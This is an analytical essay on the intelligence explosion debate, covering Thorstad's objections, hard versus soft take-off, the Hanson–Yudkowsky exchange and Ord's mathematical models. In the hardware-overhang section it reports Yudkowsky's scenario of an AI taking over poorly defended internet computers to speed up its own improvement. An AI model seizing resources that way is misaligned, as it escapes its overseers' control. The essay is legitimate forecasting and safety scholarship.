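Bostrom bases this on the history of computing. Suppose a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort from human designers, which he thought was roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. A system with twice the capacity then gains twice as many units a year from the same effort, so each unit must take half as much effort. If the system joins the design work, at first contributing as much effort as the humans, its capacity doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before the 18-month mark, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

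Bostrom also gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. The first working emulation of a brain could have many obvious inefficiencies to remove. An AI system could absorb a huge library or move to better hardware. A single insight could produce superintelligence in one leap, or a system's general reasoning could become good enough for it to start improving itself.

Thorstad accepts that emulations, data and hardware could all bring improvements, but sees no reason to expect the improvements to be large and sustained enough for an explosion. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that the knowledge in it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. Training language models on enormous amounts of text has since provided something close to a test. It made them much more capable, but not suddenly superintelligent. Thorstad says that, without further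 evidence, appeals to a clever insight or a general reasoner do little more than restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. That is fair, although people can now test the claim about general reasoning. Bostrom's argument from history needs a longer answer, because it depends on what counts as a unit of intelligence.

### Ideas that get harder to find

One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt concerns the burden of proof. The others are reasons to expect growth to slow down.

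Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but the remaining ones are cleverer and live deeper. Chip research followed this pattern. The industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips between 1971 and 2014, but by the end it needed eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the pace. Thorstad argues that giving the work to AI would not solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in the remaining research problems rather than in the researchers. He allows that AI might cope better with one cause of the difficulty, the growing amount of knowledge that researchers have to master.

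Even a slow decline in the size of improvements adds up over many generations. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is a twentieth smaller than the one before, the system levels off at about seven times its starting level. Someone who watched only the first few generations would hardly notice the decline.

The most important reply is a reader's comment on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper. The reader objected to a claim on Thorstad's blog that the pace of doubling will steadily slow if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. The pace need not slow, because the amount of research may grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 50% more work than the one before, but also doubles the work that AI researchers can do in a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. All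 later doublings would happen within four years of the start. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the one before, the doublings would take 1 year, 1½ years, 2¼ years and so on.

The reader was right about the logic, and noted that the published paper avoids the mistake. In a similar exchange under Riley Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, another reader pointed out that standard economic models of innovation give runaway growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can replace most human labour and the economy can keep producing more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one obstacle among several, and that anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that growth would be strong enough to overcome them.

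Once both sides make these concessions, their remaining disagreement is more empirical than logical. They disagree about whether AI research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and researchers can try to measure both.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's next reason is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. In an example he borrows from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up without limit and the rest not at all, the whole algorithm can become only ten times faster. Self-improving AI also depends on mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad does not believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The algorithms themselves may already be close to the best possible.

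A commenter on Harris's summary objected that developers can often substitute one input to AI progress for another, so the inputs are not independent bottlenecks. If data runs short, developers can look for algorithms that need less of it or use compute to generate more. If algorithms stop improving, they can use more compute and data. Thorstad's example assumes that nothing can be substituted for the slow tenth.

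The example also supports a weaker conclusion than Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck would be enough to *halt* an explosion. The bottleneck in the example limits the speed-up to a factor of ten, which would be a very large change in the pace of AI research. The reader's reply is also limited, because substitution gets harder the further developers take it, and clever algorithms cannot completely replace experiments. How far one input can replace another is a quantitative question, and the answer may differ between software and chip factories.

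Physical limits are harder to dispute. When Thorstad wrote, the transistors in the best circuits were only about ten atoms wide. Chips also overheat if too much energy flows through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He concludes that every route to better AI will eventually run into similar limits.

Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but thinks it unlikely that the human brain is anywhere near them. He also lists resource shortages among his defeaters, so if a lack of energy stopped AI from improving, his conclusion that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters" would still be true, even if superintelligence never came. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against a forecast than against Chalmers's argument. A forecast depends on whether AI would reach physical limits before or after it had far surpassed people. Thorstad's examples show that the limits exist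 and already affect chips, but not how far above human ability they lie.

### Does better hardware make AI more intelligent?

Thorstad's last reason is that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible.

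This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points as the opponent. Each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten, so when the rating rises in a straight line, the ratio grows exponentially. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had used the same fact about scales to argue against the singularity. Walsh thought AI could surpass people without runaway growth. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined Walsh's six arguments and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

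The choice of scale for measuring intelligence is a problem for both sides. Chalmers admits that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are too vague to distinguish a 10% gain from a 5% one.

The dispute about Bostrom's reading of history also depends on the scale. Thorstad objects that research effort was not constant and that intelligence did not rise in proportion to hardware. The point about effort barely weakens Bostrom's argument. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many units as a doubling in 1971. If it took eighteen times the effort, the effort per unit still fell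 by a factor of more than 100,000. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense therefore fell almost as steeply as he assumed, and his formula still reaches infinity on a finite date when the corrected figure is used.

The correction about intelligence matters much more. If intelligence rises by one equal step each time hardware doubles, the same 43 years produced about 21 steps, and each step took more effort than the last. On this measure, recalcitrance *rose* eighteen-fold, so Bostrom's historical evidence counts against him. The two calculations use the same data and differ only in the unit of intelligence.

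### Counting researchers instead of intelligence

Several replies to Thorstad avoid this difficulty by leaving intelligence out of the argument. The reader who objected to the sentence from Thorstad's blog agreed that "intelligence" is too vague to support a tight argument, and suggested looking at the cost of research instead. If investment in AI makes a year's worth of research work cheap enough, quickly enough, effective research could grow without any obvious limit. AI could then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, though this would not prove that it will be orders of magnitude more intelligent.

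A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its AI, even if the AI is not twice as intelligent. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) presents a mathematical model of AI progress. By default, the number of AI researchers in the model grows in direct proportion to effective compute, which is compute adjusted for software efficiency.

A commenter on the paper challenged this assumption, arguing that five copies of a chatbot do not produce research ideas that are five times as good, and that identical copies have the same training and the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a leading AI company can either duplicate Ava, a talented researcher, many times or hire the same number of other people. The duplicates would start with identical ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems. The new hires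 would come from a limited pool of talent, so each would on average be worse than the last. Kirk-Giannini therefore expected the copies to contribute roughly in proportion to their number.

The commenter accepted this for a few Avas but argued that a whole company of them would be brittle because they would all share the same biases. Science also benefits from fierce disagreement between people with different backgrounds. This objection is stronger than the one about chatbots, because a thousand copies may well complete a thousand routine experiments without finding a thousand good ideas. Developers could reduce the problem by training copies differently, and could measure it by giving research problems to teams of different sizes and checking how quickly the benefit of adding copies falls.

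### How much growth is enough?

Part of the disagreement is about what "singularity" should cover. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He warns that fast growth often fades. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model, it reached infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

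A commenter on Kruus's summary asked why the growth had to last, since a few days of an intelligence explosion might be enough. The answer was that a short burst would be impressive, like population growth, but not a complete break in history. The commenter replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent beings and no longer control their own fate, whatever happens to the growth rate afterwards. More data could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides use different definitions.

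How much Thorstad's objections matter depends partly on which version of the singularity hypothesis is being defended. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. Similarly, the abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme take-offs highly improbable but finds it credible that AI could quickly improve itself enough to matter for safety. Diminishing returns are a much bigger obstacle to the strong version. For example, if gains in capability started at 10% and shrank by a twentieth each generation, AI would pass twice its starting capability in the ninth generation but never reach a hundred times that starting level.

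## Hard and soft take-off

People disagree about how AI would go from human level to superintelligence. They usually call this take-off "hard" or "soft", but these words mix three questions: how long it would take, whether AI's abilities would jump at some point along the way, and whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

### Duration, jumps and leads

A take-off can be fast without any jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls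 growth that speeds up along a single trend "continuous, but fast".

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump, or break with the earlier trend, by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI. If chess programs have been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gains 250 at once, the jump is worth five years. By this standard, an intelligence explosion need not contain a jump, because each step may be only slightly faster than the last. The explosion could still look like a jump to people living through it.

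A jump also does not have to lead to a fast take-off. A new method could bring ten years' progress overnight and then be very hard to improve. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one: that AGI will emerge suddenly, and that its aftermath will be explosive.

How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI capability doubles every two years, a project that is six months ahead of its nearest rival is 19% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Fast progress can therefore leave one project dominant even without a sudden jump in capability, unless its rivals can copy what it does.

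### Measuring speed by the calendar or by the economy

Bostrom classified take-offs by how long human-level AI might take to become superintelligent, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on his book. A fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, instead defines a hard take-off as one lasting "minutes, days, or months", so a three-month take-off is hard by that definition and moderate by Bostrom's. To illustrate a fast take-off, the French AI safety centre CeSIA asks readers to imagine progress as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 happening every day.

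Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test for a slow take-off in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. World output must double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in *T* years grows at an average annual rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo applied the test to rough estimates of past output and found that only two doublings failed it, both before 3000 BC.

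A "slow" take-off in this sense can still be alarmingly fast. Suppose the world economy doubles in four years and then doubles again in the fifth. It would quadruple in five years, compared with 47 years at a growth rate of 3% a year. Governments would have four years of 19% annual growth as a warning, which is about one term of office in many countries. Bostrom would call a transition of that length moderate.

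Conversely, the test can count a take-off as fast even when AI improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year while human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when the two are equal. Total output has then grown by 98% over the previous four years, just short of the doubling that Christiano requires for a slow take-off. If human output grows by 3% a year, the take-off counts as slow. If human output stays constant but AI output quadruples every year, total output grows by only about 50% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the take-off clearly counts as fast.

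Yudkowsky raised a different objection to the test in 2021. He expected laws and bureaucracy to keep AI from transforming the economy, so growth would stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Under the test, this would count as a fast take-off even if AI's abilities had risen gradually. Christiano's test is useful for judging how much economic warning people would get, but it is a poor measure of progress inside AI companies.

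### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky began in blog posts in late 2008 and continued in person in 2011. Yudkowsky predicted a "foom", in which a small team would find some deep insights and build an AI able to rewrite itself, and within weeks or even hours the AI would be far more intelligent than anything else around. Hanson thought this scenario was unlikely but deserved some researchers' attention. He expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, and thought brain emulations might come first.

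Yudkowsky and Hanson cared less about how long the take-off would last than about whether it would be local. Near the end of their 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky said that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". In 2011 they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

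Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone, and had set out to exploit the kind of loop that Yudkowsky feared. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users gradually accumulates.

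Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because its output did not do enough to improve the team's own ability to make improvements. An AI that rewrites itself changes the mind doing the work, whereas a better word processor leaves its user's brain as it was. This difference is real, but it does not show that the AI's loop would be strong enough for a hard take-off. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to become more than 10²⁰ times as capable in about a week. Yudkowsky called that figure too high. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could develop advanced nanotechnology.

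### A missing insight

Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on the mind's architecture, and that good architecture comes mostly from deep insights. If one crucial insight is missing, AI may stay weak for years and then gain many abilities at once when somebody finds it. Bostrom makes a similar argument about a single insight. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes his claim that the AI "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level".

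Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* places another threshold at the point where an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. He expected a sudden change then, because the AI could improve every part of its own design.

Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one new city outcompete all the others, because a city's success depends on getting many interdependent details right. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason. AI Impacts argues more generally that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. The group would find the argument for a jump in AI compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

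### A stock of hardware already in place

According to the hardware-overhang argument, if the missing ingredient is software, the computers to run it may already exist, as Vinge expected. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that needs another fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes the AI only ten times faster, the fifty years of work would take five, and every later improvement would also run on the extra machines.

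Training an AI system creates a related overhang because it takes far more compute than running one copy. A developer who has just finished training could therefore run many copies almost immediately.

AI Impacts has a good reply to both versions. If adding hardware brings large gains, developers have good reason to add it earlier, and little will be left unused by the time AI reaches human level. Copying also makes little difference if each copy replaces software that was only slightly worse. A large stock of hardware can amplify a jump with another cause, but it is hard to see how it could cause one by itself. The argument therefore depends heavily on the missing insight. Without that insight, spare hardware could still shorten the take-off, even if it caused no jump.

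### From ape to human

Yudkowsky took the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that minds can cross a threshold where a few final changes turn narrow abilities into general ones. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, by the figure he used, and their brains have much the same anatomy. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations, and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable even on a smaller scale. In 2008 he said that the evidence only "lightly suggests" such a threshold, since the two lines had been separate long enough for many complex adaptations to evolve.

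According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano gives this comparison some weight but thinks it leaves out optimization for performance. Evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science. An ability that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect of something else, but AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find the somewhat useful versions first. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success to language and to sharing inventions across large groups, more than to a leap in individual intelligence.

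Yudkowsky answered that whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change that opened up many new fields at once, so such changes must exist. This seems right, but the example does not show that AI developers will find such a change before they have built weaker general systems. It is also a single case, and even the sudden part of it took tens of thousands of years.

### Thinking faster than people

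Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed AI could therefore think far faster than people, even on a computer with less total computing power than a brain. By his figures, a processor completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years. He saw no reason why a take-off should happen at a pace that people find comfortable.

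A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that the brain makes up for slow neurons by running enormous numbers of them at once, so comparing the speed of single steps is misleading. Language models support the objection. They write much faster than people, but nowhere near the twenty million times faster suggested by the ratio of two billion steps per second to a hundred, because each word takes a huge number of operations. Even a fast-thinking AI would also have to wait for experiments and training runs. Speed is therefore a good reason to expect AI to shorten the parts of research that consist of thought, but no particular reason to expect a sudden jump.

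### Weaker versions arrive first

Christiano's 2018 essay argues that weaker AI should transform the world before anyone builds AI powerful enough to take it over. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. If someone can raise the money to train the more powerful system, it would have been worth someone else's while to spend half as much six months earlier on a system that was merely very profitable. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. He later gave a fast take-off roughly a 30% chance.

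Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions come first but denied that their effects would be proportionate. The Wright brothers' early prototypes did not fly under power at all, let alone 80% as well as their successful aeroplane. Similarly, he compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each round of fissions is 0.999 times the size of the last but keeps growing if the factor is 1.001.

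The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction leaves out how long each round takes. Fissions follow one another within a tiny fraction of a second, whereas training a new leading model takes about three months. At that pace, a process growing by a factor of 1.001 each round would take 173 years to double. Crossing the threshold would therefore make little difference at first. A hard take-off would need either much shorter rounds or a growth factor that quickly rose well above 1.

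*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a different kind of threshold. In this model, a task consists of many decisions, and people must tell the AI what they want whenever it cannot infer this, as well as check and correct its work. A task twice as long therefore takes twice as much human effort, however capable the AI is, until the AI needs no help at all and human effort stops growing with the length of the task.

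In Liang's simulations, most of the saving in human effort comes before the sharp transition, which weakens the evidence for a sudden change. Human effort per decision fell from 1.05 units to 0.06 as the share of people's intentions that the AI could infer rose from zero to 99%. Liang also considers the sharp transition the most likely of the model's predictions to be wrong, because an AI that learned during a task could make the change gradual.

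### Whether knowledge spreads

Hanson's case against a single dominant project depended on information leaking between competitors. The first humans displaced their relatives almost completely because the two groups could share little of what they knew. With farming and industry, outsiders could copy the new methods, and the pioneers needed suppliers and customers. He expected shared standards to have the same effect on AI.

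Yudkowsky replied that AI projects resembled species, which share genes only among their own members. Each project of the time had its own architecture and wrote most of its own code. Even if two AIs learned what an apple was, they would represent it differently, so neither could directly use the other's concept. He therefore expected one AI to improve mainly on its own, with its rivals unable to absorb the gains.

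### How the predictions have fared

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, became the leading approach to AI after the 2008 debate, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had predicted this. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers have since made a lot of progress by doing something close to that. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has also advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's scenario look less likely.

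Hanson did better on another point when he said that AI would have to inherit large parts of "the vast human content heritage". Language models have done so by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a good design to need much less of this content. Yudkowsky also dismissed neural networks and thought that people who wanted to build AI without understanding intelligence were fooling themselves, but developers have since built very capable systems that they understand poorly.

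Yudkowsky believes that events since 2008 have gone further in his direction than he had argued, because fairly simple methods produced general abilities early. That is a fair reading of how general the models are, but large companies, rather than a small team in a basement, trained them over many years on large numbers of chips. The abilities grew from one model to the next. Rivals have often caught up within months because the companies use similar architectures, hire one another's staff and learn from published work. This record so far favours Hanson's view that no single project would gain a large lead.

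It also favours Christiano's claim that weaker AI systems would arrive first and make money. AI companies' revenues were growing several-fold a year well before AI could replace their researchers. His economic prediction remains untested because world output has grown far more slowly than 19% a year, which Yudkowsky would also expect at this stage.

### Telling the views apart in advance

Both views predict weaker systems, so the existence of such systems favours neither. Better evidence is how much those systems achieve, and for how long, before more powerful ones replace them. Christiano's view predicts that economic growth will rise well above its usual rate while people still do important parts of AI research. Ordinary growth throughout that period would count against him, but it would only weakly support a hard take-off, because *AGI is not a milestone* also predicts no immediate effect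 on the world. That paper argues that no threshold of AI capability has special significance. Industries with few legal barriers, such as software, should provide a clearer test, because regulation cannot explain a lack of growth there.

AI companies could also track how research speeds up as they automate more of it. If AI did its share instantly, automating 90% of the work would make research ten times faster, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times faster. The speed-up is smooth but becomes very steep as automation nears 100%. If the move from 90% to 99% takes five years, society will see the effects of tenfold acceleration first, but if it takes a month, there will be almost no warning. A company that regularly recorded the share of research it had automated could see which was more likely.

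A jump in AI's abilities would be evidence for a hard take-off if it appeared on a measure that developers had already been trying hard to improve. AI Impacts says that one such case in recent AI progress would make it expect more. A sudden gain on a neglected test is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that the ape comparison is weak.

A separate indicator is how far the best project is ahead of its rivals. Hanson's view predicts that competitors will keep catching up even as AI does more of the research, while Yudkowsky's predicts that the gap will widen once a system can improve itself. Released products are an imperfect guide to this gap, because a company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it.

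## The mathematics of runaway growth

How fast a take-off would be, and whether it would keep getting faster, depends on how the speed of AI progress changes as AI improves. Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe this with some version of one equation:

**rate of improvement = k × A^p**

Here A is the level of AI technology, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. When p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When p is ½, the yearly gains get larger, but each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before, so percentage growth slows. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. When p is 2, that fraction is one half, as in Chalmers's series of 2 + 1 + ½ + … years.

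The date of the singularity depends heavily on how far p is above 1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), sets both k and the starting level of A to 1. A then reaches infinity after one unit of time if p = 2, ten units if p = 1.1, and a hundred if p = 1.01. The singularity comes later as p approaches 1 and disappears only when p equals 1.

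### From human researchers to AI researchers

To find out what p might be for AI, several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones (1995) proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

**rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. The parameter β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.

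With a constant number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Jones was responding to earlier models, which predicted that a larger research workforce would bring permanently faster growth. This did not fit the record of industrialized economies. In Jones's model, steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, technology grows by 1.2% a year if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year.

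AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Let A measure software efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI does all the work, research labour is compute (C) multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

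**rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)**

Over a short period, compute changes little compared with software, so the model holds C constant. The growth exponent is then p = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

Researchers often express the same threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, which is more than enough to double effort again. Estimating r from past data is difficult, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1.

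How quickly efficiency grows depends heavily on the gap between λ and β. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling after full automation takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 19 months | 21 months |
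| 0.1 | 93% | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0 | 100% | 40 months | never |
| −0.1 | 107% | 56 months | never |

The threshold looks abrupt in the last column but not in the third. A thousandfold gain takes 30 months when λ is slightly above β and 56 months when it is slightly below. The next thousandfold gain separates the paths much more, taking another 15 months in the first case and 111 in the second. If software can improve only a thousandfold before it reaches a limit, whether r is just above or just below 1 makes a fairly modest difference.

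The ratio r also does not determine the speed of growth. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the doublings take about five years in total. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but λ − β falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the doublings take nearly ten years in total.

### What the simple equation leaves out

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in AI labour rather than in intelligence, because A measures efficiency. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

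*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a less optimistic reason for separating capability from efficiency. If research labour were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead treats progress as having two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute must be spread over more tasks. Lasting acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 on both, and the lower return limits the pace. It does not require full automation, because the human share of tasks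 can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the assumption that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ stayed at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more would increase the speed without limit. But a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more of today's engineers, since they would have to find, make and test several improvements in sequence. Training runs also contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips does not shorten that wait.

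Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing up research and recombining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate but would not keep raising it. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but thinks estimates of r alone cannot establish this.

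Other feedback loops could make growth more explosive than the software equation implies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors whose discoveries help one another, in an economy whose extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors causes growth to reach a singularity within six years.

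### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord's main criticism is that the standard equation treats two kinds of explosive growth as one. If the rate of improvement is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential also reaches infinity on a finite date. Tadepalli's model likewise produces a singularity whenever it produces lasting acceleration. Ord shows that this link comes from the choice of equation.

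To see why, let the rate of improvement be any positive function of A, written f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level. Adding up these times gives the total time from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

**total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity**

A singularity occurs if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The total is finite for A^1.1 but infinite for both A and A × log A, even though A × log A grows faster than A. A × log A produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes this kind of growth from a true singularity.

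Suppose A starts at 2 and grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, and the first doubling takes four months. The next two doublings together take another four months, as do the next four and then the next eight. The number of doublings in each four-month period keeps rising but is always finite.

Growth under A × log A can be far more dramatic than growth towards a singularity. At 59 months, the example with λ − β = 0.1 is less than a month from its singularity but has gone through only about 64 doublings, compared with more than 27,000 under A × log A. The presence of a singularity in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much change the model predicts before the singularity.

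Growth of this form could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Sandberg quotes a similar argument from Kurzweil, that the benefit of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. But only a narrow range of functions behaves this way. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again, and Ord concedes that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily make growth too slow to fall within the range. Ord would have considered this case little more than an interesting footnote, except that the equations also leave out the time each round of improvement takes.

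### Loops that take time

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Real feedback loops have a delay, which Ord compares to that of a microphone placed 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for people to notice. In AI research, one cycle of the feedback loop can take months.

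If every turn takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of turns fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if the gains grow extremely fast. For example, if each turn adds A² to A and takes three months, A rises from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 within a year. A is still finite on every date, whereas the continuous equation with p = 2 would reach infinity in finite time.

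A singularity becomes possible if the turns get shorter. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time and proves what he names the Singularity Theorem. A reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added together for infinitely many turns, come to a finite total.
2. The gains in A, added together for the same turns, have no upper limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns happen before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays bounded. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish by a fixed date, and A grows past every level by then.

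A process that fails one condition does not produce a singularity, however easily it meets the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10^600 after four turns, at time 2.1, but there is no singularity because the turn times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, have no finite total. In another example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This produces a singularity after about 100 units of time, although A has risen by less than 500 one unit before the end.

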